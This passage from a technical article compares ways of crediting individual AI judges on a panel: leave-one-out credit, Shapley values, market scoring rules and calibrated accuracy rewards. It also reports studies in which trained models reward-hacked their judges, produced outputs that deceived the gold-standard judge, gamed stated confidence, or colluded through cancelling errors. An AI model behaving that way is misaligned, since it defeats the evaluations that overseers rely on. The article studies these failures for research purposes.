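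credit of judge i = G(all reports) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) × G(judge i reports a, the others as before)

They call it the Aristocrat Utility, and the version with a fixed default the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film. Suppose D reports 0.3 half the time and 0.9 the other half. In case 1 the panel's loss is then 0.2304 or 0.1296, averaging 0.18, so D's credit is −0.0504 for reporting 0.3 and +0.0504 for reporting 0.9. Removing D gives almost the same credits, −0.0498 and +0.0510, because dropping a report from a mean is the same as replacing it with the mean of the others, which here is 0.575 and happens to be close to D's average of 0.6.

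Under mild assumptions, the variant that subtracts the average gives the clearest signal of all rewards of this form. But the average depends on how the agent currently behaves, and a new reward changes that behaviour, so the average is soon out of date. Wolpert and Tumer therefore suggested using a fixed default close to the agent's average action, which in their experience almost always worked far better than removing the agent.

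### Why the panel's goal stays the same

The subtracted result acts as a baseline, so it leaves each judge's average gradient unchanged, and the proof is short. Let a be judge i's report on one attempt, o the reports of the others, and b(o) the amount that the trainer subtracts. Averaged over judge i's possible reports, the subtraction changes the policy-gradient update by

−Σₐ π(a) b(o) ∇ log π(a) = −b(o) Σₐ ∇π(a) = −b(o) ∇1 = 0

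The first step uses the identity π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a). The rest follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The proof requires that b(o) does not depend on what judge i reported. The result without judge i meets this condition as long as the others did not see judge i's report before making their own. A fixed default also meets it, as does the average over judge i's possible reports, which depends on how likely the judge is to give each report but not on the one it gave. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues use this argument in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) to answer the worry about outdated averages. The average changes as the agent learns, but its expected contribution to the gradient is zero at each stage.

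On average, then, leave-one-out credit updates every judge exactly as the shared reward would. Only the noise differs, and the reduction can be large. In the earlier model, where the reward is the sum of the judges' contributions, a panel of nine needed about 32 attempts to make one judge's effect clear. Subtracting the result without that judge leaves only its own contribution, so one right attempt and one wrong attempt would be enough.

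Real aggregation rules do not separate this neatly, so the remaining noise depends on what the trainer subtracts. Li and colleagues prove in their theorem on baselines that the ideal constant to subtract is the average reward, with each attempt weighted by the squared size of its gradient. This weighted average is 0.2 for the judge that votes "flawed" in 80 percent of its attempts, which is why subtracting 0.2 removed all the variation in that example.

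### Measuring devices, StarCraft and wildfires

An early test of difference rewards resembles a panel more than most later tests do. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003), Tumer and Wolpert simulated collections of 100 to 1,000 faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. The task was to choose a subset whose average error was as close to zero as possible. Each device had a learning agent that decided whether to include it, and the agents had 200 time steps to learn.

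With 100 devices, agents trained on the shared reward had difficulty learning, and a simple search that kept any improvement did better. Agents trained on the average-subtracting variant did best, and with 1,000 devices their lead over the search grew to a factor of twenty. Having more devices helps even a random selection, because more errors can cancel, but the average-subtracting variant improved faster than random selection, while the fixed-default version did not. The result is good evidence that less noise helps large groups learn, but because the errors never changed, it provides no evidence about new cases.

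Computing a difference reward normally means running the task again for each agent, which is impossible in an environment nobody can rewind, such as the strategy game StarCraft. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, replaces the extra runs with a critic, a neural network that predicts the team's future reward for each action one agent could take while the others' actions stay fixed. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over all the actions it could have taken.

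Foerster and colleagues tested COMA with teams of three to five units in four combat scenarios, using 35 training runs for each. COMA's average win rates were 87, 81, 82 and 47 percent. With the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline shared by all agents, the rates were 83, 71, 76 and 39 percent.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes COMA as very influential but not widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. One of them, MAPPO, gives all agents the same advantage estimate and does very well on standard benchmarks.

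The critic may be more to blame than the idea of difference rewards. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator that can replay any moment of a fire with the same random events. Eight agents control hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. For the exact difference reward, the simulator repeats each step without one agent's firefighting and measures how much more burns. Training used MAPPO throughout, and performance was a burn score based on how long each part of the map burned, with lower scores being better:

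- **Shared reward:** 26.6 percent.
- **Exact difference reward:** 20.9 percent, and better than the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs.
- **Credit from a COMA-style critic:** no better than the shared reward.

The critics did well on the usual check, explaining about 90 percent of the variance in the team's return. But the credit they assigned to single actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay, and they ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Credit is a difference between two predictions, and small errors in those predictions can be larger than the difference itself. A critic's training data also include only the outcome of the action that an agent took, so the critic has to extrapolate to the others.

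This is the best evidence so far that exact difference rewards can beat a shared reward when the learning algorithm is the same. It doesn't perfectly match the proof above, because an agent's earlier actions affect the fire from which later comparisons start. This complication doesn't arise for judges that vote once on each case.

### A test with language models

CCPO, the method of Li and colleagues, applies the idea to the two language models described earlier, one that thinks about a mathematics problem and one that writes the answer. The second model also answers the problem alone, and the first model's credit is the pair's result minus the result of that solo answer.

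CCPO's small gains on the main test, MATH500, did not hold on every test or with every training algorithm. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, three base models scored 10 to 15 points higher with CCPO than with the shared reward, but the fourth dropped from 57.5 to 45 percent. With another training algorithm, one model fell from 87.0 to 84.4 percent on MATH500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation because of the solo answers, so the comparison is only weak evidence for either scheme.

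It also may not test leave-one-out credit cleanly. Removing the second model would leave no answer to score, so that model received a blend of the joint and solo results instead. The solo answers are also fresh samples, independent of what the first model wrote on a given attempt. Since the training algorithm already subtracts the average reward for each problem, the solo answers cannot help distinguish the first model's better attempts at a problem from its worse ones, and they probably add noise.

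### Recounting the votes

Panels avoid most of these difficulties. When judges report independently, judge i's absence would not have changed the other reports, so the trainer can work out the verdict without judge i by applying the aggregation rule again to the remaining reports. Computing the ten credits in the table above required no simulator, critic or second reading of the answer by any judge, and no labels beyond the checked answer already used to score the verdict.

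A recount is exact and takes little compute. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent introduces no bias if no later agent reads its message. The same four reports also appear in both terms of the subtraction, so much of their random variation cancels, unlike in CCPO, which uses fresh samples.

The average-subtracting variant is nearly as easy to compute. For a yes-or-no vote, the trainer computes the result under each possible vote and weights it by the probability that the judge would cast that vote. If the judge reasons in writing before voting, the trainer has to estimate this probability, which it can do by running the judge several times on the same case.

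If five independent judges each make eight attempts at a case, the trainer can combine their 40 reports into 8⁵ = 32,768 different panels and score them all with only arithmetic. The trainer can then average each report's result over every combination of the other judges' reports, which leaves little of the noise that made the shared reward slow to learn from. Once the trainer also subtracts each judge's own average, the shared reward and the average-subtracting credit become identical. For independent judges, then, leave-one-out credit has a real advantage over a shared reward, but it comes mostly from using the available reports well. Recounts are still limited under a majority vote, because they often return the same verdict and so give a credit of zero.

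### When judges read one another

The recount mismeasures a judge's contribution if judges discuss the case before they vote. Suppose A speaks first in case 1 and points out the flaw, which moves D from 0.3 to 0.7 and E from 0.2 to 0.6. The panel's mean rises to 0.68 and its loss falls to 0.1024. A recount without A's report gives a mean of 0.625 and a loss of 0.1406, so A's credit is 0.038. But without A's explanation, D and E would not have moved. The mean would have been 0.425 and the loss 0.3306, so A's true contribution was 0.228.

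The recount misses five sixths of this contribution. A earned 0.100 when it persuaded nobody, so a judge trained this way would earn more credit by withholding its evidence. The proof also fails here, because the other judges' reports now depend on what A said. The subtracted amount therefore depends on it too, and the average gradient is no longer that of the shared reward.

One remedy is to rerun the discussion without A. This restores the condition in the proof, but Chen and colleagues point out that it measures the value of A's presence, not of what A said. The resulting offset is the same for every message A might have written at that point, so it does not affect which of A's messages training favours, but it can mislead anyone who compares credits between judges. Chen and colleagues estimated the offset in 150 cases with a team of three models. In the 52 cases where the first message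 had an above-median influence on the final answer and its alternatives differed in value, the mean offset was +0.02 because positive and negative offsets nearly cancelled. Their average absolute size was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of that must be sampling error.

Their own method, C3, replaces an agent's message instead of removing the agent. It returns to the point where the agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to a final result. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives. Apart from sampling noise, this credit is exact if the record contains everything that later agents read. A hidden memory or a database that has since changed would make it inexact.

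On a team of two, C3's ranking of the alternatives using four continuations per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference that used 16, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. When Chen and colleagues used C3 for training, the team averaged 82.8 percent on MATH500 over five runs, compared with 74.5 percent under a shared score. Both methods had eight complete runs per problem, so this is a fairer comparison than CCPO's. The differences on three other tests were not statistically significant.

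Credit is harder to assign in long discussions. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It was so low in the chain of ten mainly because the first agent only restated the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differed in value. An early remark in a long debate between judges might be just as hard to credit.

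*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) offers an approximation that takes less computation, for agents that act in a fixed order. It treats the team's expected reward as a sum of one term per agent and estimates the terms by regression. Each agent's credit then has a direct part, from its own term, and an indirect part, from its effect on later agents. The indirect part disappears when no agent reads another's output, which is when a recount works.

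COSAC lowered training regret, the reward lost while learning, by 17 percent on science questions compared with the best other method without a critic. It is less useful for judges because its saving comes from scoring fewer results, and scoring a verdict takes almost no compute once the checked answer is known. Most of the compute goes to having the judges continue the discussion, which COSAC still requires. Its basic version also ignores interactions between agents, which are present in both a majority vote and the Brier loss of an average.

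Many panels could combine the two approaches. If the judges discuss a case and then vote simultaneously, their final votes are independent given the discussion, so a recount is enough to credit the votes. A re-run is needed only to credit the messages.

### Errors that cancel still earn credit

Leave-one-out credit has the same average gradient as the shared reward and therefore the same optimum. So it seems not to prevent learner collusion by itself, although no experiment has tested this on judges. Jeffares and colleagues found collusion in joint training that used exact gradients, without sampling noise from the other members, so reducing that noise is unlikely to prevent it.

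Leave-one-out credit can make colluding judges look more valuable than accurate ones. Suppose five judges score an answer that deserves 6 out of 10. Three report 6, and two colluding judges report 9 and 3. The mean is 6, so the squared error is zero. Without the 9, the mean would be 5.25, and without the 3, it would be 6.75. Either way, the squared error would be 0.5625, so each colluding judge receives a credit of 0.5625. Removing an accurate judge would leave the mean at 6, so the other three receive zero.

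The faulty measuring devices show the same effect, but there it is harmless because the agents' whole task was to find errors that cancel. On a panel it is dangerous because the errors may stop cancelling on new cases or when a judge becomes unavailable. An operator who used these credits to decide which judges to keep would keep the two inaccurate ones and remove the three accurate ones first.

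## When does leave-one-out credit vanish, and what can replace it?

Under a majority vote, leave-one-out credit is often zero. In case 1, A, B and C vote "flawed" and D and E vote "sound". If A, B or C had voted the other way, the verdict would have changed, so each is a pivotal judge. If D or E had switched, the vote would have been four to one for the same verdict. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the trainer replaces each vote in turn with its opposite. The verdict in case 1 is correct, so A, B and C get a credit of 1, while D and E get 0, although both were wrong. In case 2 the verdict is wrong, so A, B and C get −1. D and E again get 0, although both were right.

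### How often is a judge pivotal?

Take a panel of n = 2m + 1 judges who vote independently, each with probability p of being right. A judge is pivotal when the other 2m judges split evenly. There are C(2m, m) ways to choose which m of them are right, and each of these has probability pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ, so

probability of being pivotal = C(2m, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ᵐ

At p = 0.7, this probability is 0.265 for a panel of five, 0.136 for nine, and about 1 in 77,000 for 101. It is approximately (4p(1 − p))ᵐ / √(πm), so it falls exponentially with panel size unless the judges are guessing (p = 0.5), in which case it is still 8 percent for 101 judges.

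This is partly appropriate, because one judge's improvement is worth very little to a large panel. Nine such judges reach the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and 101 of them almost always do. But the formula gives the same probability of being pivotal for p and 1 − p. On a case so misleading that each judge has only a 30 percent chance of being right, a panel of 101 is almost always wrong, yet a judge is still pivotal only once in 77,000 votes, so the judges get almost no blame. Judges tend to err on the same cases, so even a panel that is good overall can meet cases like this.

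By the same calculation, a correct vote earns more credit on average over the other judges' votes than an incorrect one, and the difference equals the probability that the judge's vote is pivotal. Under a majority vote, leave-one-out credit therefore rewards accuracy mostly in closely divided cases.

### Crediting the average

The trainer can restore a signal by scoring the panel's average report, even if the panel still decides by majority. D and E then get −0.050 and −0.070 in case 1, as in the earlier table. If the judges only vote, the trainer can score the share who vote "flawed" instead of the average probability. In case 1, that share is 60 percent, for a Brier loss of 0.16. Without D, the share would be 75 percent and the loss 0.0625, so D's credit is −0.0975. A's credit is +0.09.

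These credits also shrink as the panel grows, but only in proportion to 1/n, so multiplying by n corrects for panel size. They are largest when the other judges are badly wrong. If 31 of 101 judges vote correctly, the panel gets the case wrong and no single vote could have changed the outcome, but each correct voter still receives a credit of about 0.0097.

This changes the goal somewhat, because the average still improves when a judge moves from 0.8 to 0.9 on a flawed answer the panel would have rejected anyway. Some of the training therefore goes into verdicts that were already correct. Judges also still earn credit for errors that cancel out other judges' errors.

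### Redundant judges

Leave-one-out credit can also be zero because two judges catch the same flaw, and averaging doesn't fix this. Suppose a panel rejects an answer if any judge reports a flaw, and two judges report the same one. The verdict stays right if only one of them is removed, so each gets zero credit. An operator who read these credits as ratings might remove both judges.

He and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a simplified score for their documentation audits. Each true finding adds 0.25 to the group's score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. Members 1 and 2 both report the same true finding. The leave-one-out column follows from the same scores but is not in their paper.

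| Member | Claims | Own success | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared finding and another true one | +0.500 | +0.250 | +0.375 |
| 2 | The shared finding and a false claim | +0.188 | −0.063 | +0.063 |
| 3 | Three false claims | −0.188 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

Member 2 found a real contradiction, but member 1 had already supplied it, so member 2's leave-one-out credit reflects only the false claim. The Shapley value splits the credit for the contradiction equally between them.

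The zero is defensible, because the panel would have done as well with either one of the two judges removed, and if one stopped noticing flaws, the other would start to earn credit for them. But leave-one-out credit doesn't reward having a spare judge, which matters if a judge may later be unavailable or stop noticing that kind of flaw.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1953, as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Each gets its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble. In symbols, with G(S) for the score of a sub-panel S and |S| for its size,

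φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [G(S with i) − G(S)]

where the sum runs over all sub-panels S that do not contain judge i. With the two judges who both notice the flaw, whoever comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half.

For a majority vote, let a tie score 0.5 and an empty panel 0. Suppose that in case 1 the judges join in the order D, B, A, E, C. D is wrong, so the score stays at 0. B creates a tie (+0.5), A breaks it (+0.5), E restores it (−0.5) and C breaks it again (+0.5). The changes add up to 1, the score of the full panel, as they do in every order. Averaging over all 120 orders gives the following credits:

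| Judges | Flipped vote, case 1 | Shapley value, case 1 | Flipped vote, case 2 | Shapley value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | +0.467 | −1 | −0.267 |
| D, E | 0 | −0.200 | 0 | +0.400 |

Every judge now gets a credit with the right sign.

The usual objection to the Shapley value is that it takes too much computation. Five judges form 32 sub-panels, counting the empty one, but 101 judges form more than 10³⁰. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (2021) describes the standard remedy, which is to sample some of the orders in which judges could join the panel. Each sampled order yields one marginal contribution for every judge, so the number of calculations for p orders of m judges scales with m × p. The estimate is unbiased, and sampling more orders makes it less noisy.

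For majority votes, even sampling is unnecessary, because Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, derive an exact formula that depends only on how many members were right and how many were wrong. On ensembles of up to 150 classifiers, their program took less than a second for each of their largest two-class datasets. They used the values to decide which members to keep, and the resulting smaller ensembles were often among the most accurate. On one dataset, though, ranking members by their own accuracy did just as well.

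Sarpe and colleagues also compute the Banzhaf value, which gives every sub-panel equal weight. Most sub-panels of a large panel contain about half the judges, so the Banzhaf value would bring back some of the problem with pivotal votes.

When judges discuss a case, recounting votes no longer gives a sub-panel's verdict, and the computation needed to find it is a real obstacle. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the original run up to an absent agent's first turn and letting the remaining agents continue from there. With five judges, that could require 30 more discussions per case. They also argue that an agent earns almost no credit for duplicating another's work. That is true of leave-one-out credit, but the Shapley value splits the credit equally between two duplicates.

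### What does Shapley credit optimise?

Leave-one-out credit has the same average gradient as the shared reward, so it trains the judges to improve the full panel's verdict. Shapley credit trains them to do something else. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, proved that there is exactly one way to summarise such a game in a single number, the potential P, so that the players' marginal contributions to P add up to what the whole group earns. Those contributions are the Shapley values:

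φᵢ = P(all judges) − P(all judges except i)

The Shapley value is therefore a leave-one-out credit with P in place of the panel's score. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, restate a formula for P as an average over random groups, which rearranges to

P = Ḡ(1) + Ḡ(2)/2 + Ḡ(3)/3 + … + Ḡ(n)/n

where Ḡ(s) is the average score of all sub-panels of size s. In case 1, under a majority vote, these averages are 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so P is 1.508. Without A, two judges are right and two are wrong, every average is 0.5, and P is 1.042. The difference is 0.467, which is A's Shapley value.

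If the judges report independently, P without judge i does not depend on what judge i reported. The earlier proof about baselines then applies, and on average Shapley credit pushes every judge to raise P. For any one judge, every panel size from 1 to n counts equally, because the larger weights on small panels are offset by the judge sitting on only s/n of the sub-panels of size s. Shapley credit therefore trains judges to work in panels of every size, and the full panel supplies only 1/n of the weight.

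The credit therefore does not vanish. For 101 judges with p = 0.7, a correct vote earns on average 0.042 more than an incorrect one. This gap is more than 3,000 times the gap under leave-one-out credit. About three quarters of it comes from sub-panels of nine judges or fewer, where a single vote still matters.

The potential also changes how errors that cancel affect credit. In the earlier example of an answer that deserves 6 out of 10, leave-one-out credit rewarded only the two colluding judges, who reported 9 and 3. If an empty panel scores 0, the Shapley values are −1.33 for each colluding judge and +0.89 for each accurate one. The colluding judges get negative credit because their errors cancel in the full panel but not in sub-panels that contain only one of them.

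When the panel averages its reports and the loss is squared error, this effect can be worked out exactly. The expected error of a random sub-panel of size s is

panel error + spread × (n − s) / (s(n − 1))

This has the same form as Jeffares and colleagues' objective, average individual error − β × spread, with β = n(s − 1) / (s(n − 1)). A single judge (s = 1) gives β = 0, which is independent training, and the full panel (s = n) gives β = 1, which is joint training. Weighting the sizes as P does gives β = 0.45 for five judges, 0.51 for nine and 0.69 for 101.

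Shapley credit is then a form of partly joint training, and these values are well below those near 1, where learner collusion became severe in their experiments. A trainer with five judges who average their reports can therefore skip computing Shapley values and use an objective made up of 55 percent of the average individual error and 45 percent of the panel's error, which has the same average gradient, up to a constant. This shortcut does not work for a majority vote, and nobody appears to have tested either version on judges.

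### Sampling sub-panels directly

A trainer could get the same average gradient by drawing a size at random, drawing a sub-panel of that size, and giving each member an equal share of the sub-panel's score. This is simple but noisier, since each draw uses only one sub-panel. When the judges report independently, the trainer can score every sub-panel by recounting, so it has little reason to accept the noise for a panel of five or nine.

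The main attraction of this approach is that the trainer can choose the weights. If each member gets the sub-panel's score without the division, larger sub-panels count for more, and β for five judges rises from 0.45 to 0.68. A trainer who cares only about losing one judge might use the full panel and the panels of four in equal measure. That gives β = 0.97, which is so close to joint training that it probably offers little protection against collusion. Training therefore seems to need small sub-panels too, even if the operator never intends to use them.

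Recounting also avoids the loss of training data that Jeffares and colleagues encountered when they left out random members, because every judge still reports on every case and the trainer leaves reports out only when computing the scores.

### Shapley credit in language-model teams

SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is the most developed method named after Shapley for teams of language models. A planner breaks a question into subtasks and passes them to workers that search the web or run code. The planner and workers are all Qwen3-8B with different instructions. To credit a worker, SHARP masks its output and checks whether the final answer is still correct. This is leave-one-out credit, because SHARP only ever removes one worker from the full team, though the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. Each worker's reward is the sum of the shared reward and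 this credit, weighted equally, plus a small bonus for valid tool use.

The closest comparison is with MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method that uses only a shared reward:

| Benchmark | Shared reward (MATPO) | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline improvement of 14 percent over multi-agent methods is an average over several baselines, one of them untrained. The relative gain over MATPO is just under 6 percent. The largest difference, on MuSiQue, is seven or eight of 200 test questions, so part of it could be due to chance. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60 on that test and crediting only the workers gave 48.00, so most of the gain appeared only when both received credit. Computing the credits nearly doubled the training time per batch,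 from 684 to 1,345 seconds, and the paper doesn't report how well the shared reward would have done with the extra time.

SHARP is also one of the few papers to measure how often the credit vanishes. After training, 13.0 percent of the workers had positive credit and 4.4 percent had negative credit, which leaves about 83 percent with none. The paper interprets this to mean that much of the work was redundant or neutral. Removing one worker at a time cannot distinguish neutral work from good work that other workers duplicated, because both get zero credit.

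In one of the paper's case studies, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist. When this report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classes the worker as harmful, presumably because the answer key had the anachronistic answer. Under any method that bases credit on a reference answer, a judge who is right loses credit when the reference answer is wrong, however exactly the method divides the credit.

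The documentation audits by He and colleagues remain the best test of real Shapley values in a team of language models. In a variant where each agent could open only its own share of the documents, they tried their method with and without transferring credit to cited agents. After 20 training steps, F1 had risen by 3.0 points with the transfer and 2.5 points without it, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped almost entirely. The Shapley values themselves therefore seem to account for most of the benefit.

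Other recent work divides credit among several answers from one model. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) splits the reward for a set of candidate answers among them. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) computes Shapley values only over answers a verifier has accepted, so that an answer unlike the others earns more, a near-duplicate earns less, and the total reward stays the same. In a panel made of copies of one model, the same idea might discourage the copies from all reasoning alike, but these methods reward variety among correct answers and do not combine votes.

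### Two practices from forecasting

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score each forecaster by how much the crowd's accuracy changes when that person's forecasts are left out, averaged over many events. This is leave-one-out credit applied to an averaged forecast, so it doesn't depend on anyone being pivotal. In data on 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 current events, averaging only the forecasters with positive scores, weighted by those scores, gave better predictions than an unweighted average.

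Weights based on contribution scores also outperformed weights based only on each person's past accuracy, according to a presentation by Chen for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. Chen's explanation is that contribution favours people who know something the crowd does not. This fits the formula for leave-one-out credit under averaging. The result is encouraging for panels, but the scores were used to select and weight forecasters whose habits were already formed, not as a training signal.

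Market scoring rules, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in the early 2000s, credit forecasters for improving a shared forecast. A public probability starts at some value, and each forecaster in turn may change it. Once the truth is known, each forecaster's credit is the improvement over the previous forecast, which is negative if the forecast got worse. Suppose the probability that an answer is flawed starts at 0.5, and three judges move it to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.75. If the answer is flawed, the Brier loss goes from 0.25 to 0.04, then 0.16, then 0.0625, so the judges' credits are +0.21, −0.12 and +0.0975. These add up to 0.1875, the total improvement from the first forecast to the last.

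Each payment is a judge's marginal contribution in one particular order, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders. If two judges both know the answer, the first to speak therefore gets all the credit. Drawing the order at random for each case would make the payments fair in the long run.

The scheme is useful for training because a judge that moves only once does best by posting its honest probability. The previous forecast is already fixed when the judge acts, so subtracting its score cannot affect what the judge should report. A judge that could move again later might gain by misleading the others first and then correcting them.

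This would have other drawbacks for a panel. The judges have to work in sequence, and the last forecast is the verdict, so a careless final judge can undo everyone else's work. A judge also earns no credit for evidence that helps later judges unless its own forecast reflects that evidence.

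## What happens when each judge is rewarded for matching a checked answer?

An accuracy reward scores each judge on how well its own report matches the checked answer, regardless of what the other judges reported. It needs no recounts or sub-panels, and the other judges add no noise to it. The usual version gives a judge 1 for matching a reference label and 0 otherwise, which Hong and colleagues call the dominant way to train language-model judges.

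### Training a judge against reference labels

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had labelled. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points if it ranks the pair in the same order as the label and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. Smaller bonuses reward correct formatting, scores close to the reference scores, and a score gap at least as wide as the reference gap.

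On a test set with human labels, the larger judge's F1 rose from 59.8 before training to 75.1. Fine-tuning the same base model on the GPT-4 labels, without reinforcement learning, gave 68.0. On a test set with GPT-4 labels, the gap between the two methods was much smaller, 84.7 against 83.1. The fine-tuned model may have picked up more of GPT-4's quirks, though the two test sets differ in other ways too.

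*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model treated as the gold standard. Judges that compare two answers received a reward of 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for an invalid output. A judge built on Qwen3-8B went from 85.0 to 94.8 percent agreement with the gold standard.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for only a small part of this. The judge had already learned to imitate the larger model's written reasoning before that stage began. In the main experiments, where judges scored one answer at a time, reinforcement learning helped mostly by cutting malformed outputs from 5–10 percent to under 1 percent.

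Agreement with the gold standard was also a poor guide to how well a judge worked for training other models. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). Yet models trained with the larger judge learned to get top scores from it while their gold-standard scores fell sharply. Models trained with the smaller judge also scored well with the gold standard, but only by producing outputs that deceived both the smaller judge and the gold standard.

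An accuracy reward passes on any systematic errors in the labels to the judges. Labels from a stronger model count as checked answers only to the extent that the model is right.

The reward also gives little guidance when the verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies. Hong and colleagues compared the accuracy reward with a method that also uses annotators' written reasons for their preferences. Judges trained with the reasons did 2 to 9 percentage points better on subjective categories, while the accuracy reward remained competitive on objective ones such as mathematics and code.

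### Why a 0/1 reward makes judges overconfident

Suppose that 60 percent of the answers with a certain appearance are flawed, and that a judge votes "flawed" on them with probability p. Its expected 0/1 reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The judge's expected reward is highest at p = 1, so training pushes it to vote "flawed" every time. Anyone who treats the frequency of its votes as its confidence will then think it is certain, when the correct confidence is 60 percent. Having the judge state a probability doesn't help if the reward depends only on whether the number is above or below 0.5, because 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same reward.

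A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the judge reports the true probability. The Brier loss is one. If the answer is flawed with probability q and the judge reports r, the expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q. With q = 0.6, the average loss is 0.24 for a report of 0.6, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1. Without the squaring, the best report for q = 0.6 would again be 1, because the expected distance between the report and the truth is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, which is linear in r.

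A judge that only votes can learn to be calibrated through a small change to the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The average policy-gradient update then descends the Brier loss. (The subtracted amount depends on the judge's own vote, so unlike a baseline in the earlier sense, it changes what the judge learns.) In the 60 percent example, the average push on p becomes 2(0.6 − p), which is zero at p = 0.6. Under the 0/1 reward, it is 0.2 at every value of p. The paper itself minimises the Brier loss directly, because the labels are known and sampling would only add noise.

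Judges that reason in writing need to state their confidence as part of the report. Such a model has usually settled on its verdict before writing it, so the probability of the final word is close to 1 and gives the trainer little information. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model write both an answer and its confidence in that answer. The reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence.

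They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the text needed to answer them. They measured calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, across groups of answers with similar confidence. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term lowered the calibration error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1 percent.

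The two parts of this reward are compatible, because a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns exactly 0. If the log loss replaced the Brier loss, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer would do better. A judge that reports only the probability that an answer is flawed doesn't choose an answer itself, so neither rule gives it a reason to choose a wrong one.

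The details of the reward still matter in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies combined rewards in which the reward for correctness varies with stated confidence, and shows that models game their stated confidence on practical datasets. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained forecasting models with five proper scoring rules. The model trained on the Brier loss had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log loss had the lowest calibration error, while overall accuracy differed less. This gives some reason to train judges on the Brier loss when a panel averages their probabilities and the average is scored by the Brier loss.

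For judges that won't be retrained, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) offers an option that takes fewer resources. It averages a judge's probabilities over different orders of the options to remove any preference for a position, then corrects them with a two-parameter formula fitted to a small labelled set.

### What the five judges earn

In the running example, the accuracy reward depends on each judge's own report and the truth:

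| Judge | Report | 0/1 reward, case 1 (flawed) | Brier loss, case 1 | 0/1 reward, case 2 (sound) | Brier loss, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.04 |

A and B get the same 0/1 reward. Under the Brier loss, A's confidence lowers its loss in case 1 and raises it sharply in case 2. Over many such cases, A has a lower average loss than B if more than 75 percent of the answers are flawed.

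In case 2, D and E earn the full 0/1 reward, whereas they got nothing from leave-one-out credit under a majority vote. The accuracy reward would be the same size if the panel had 101 members.

### Where checked answers come from

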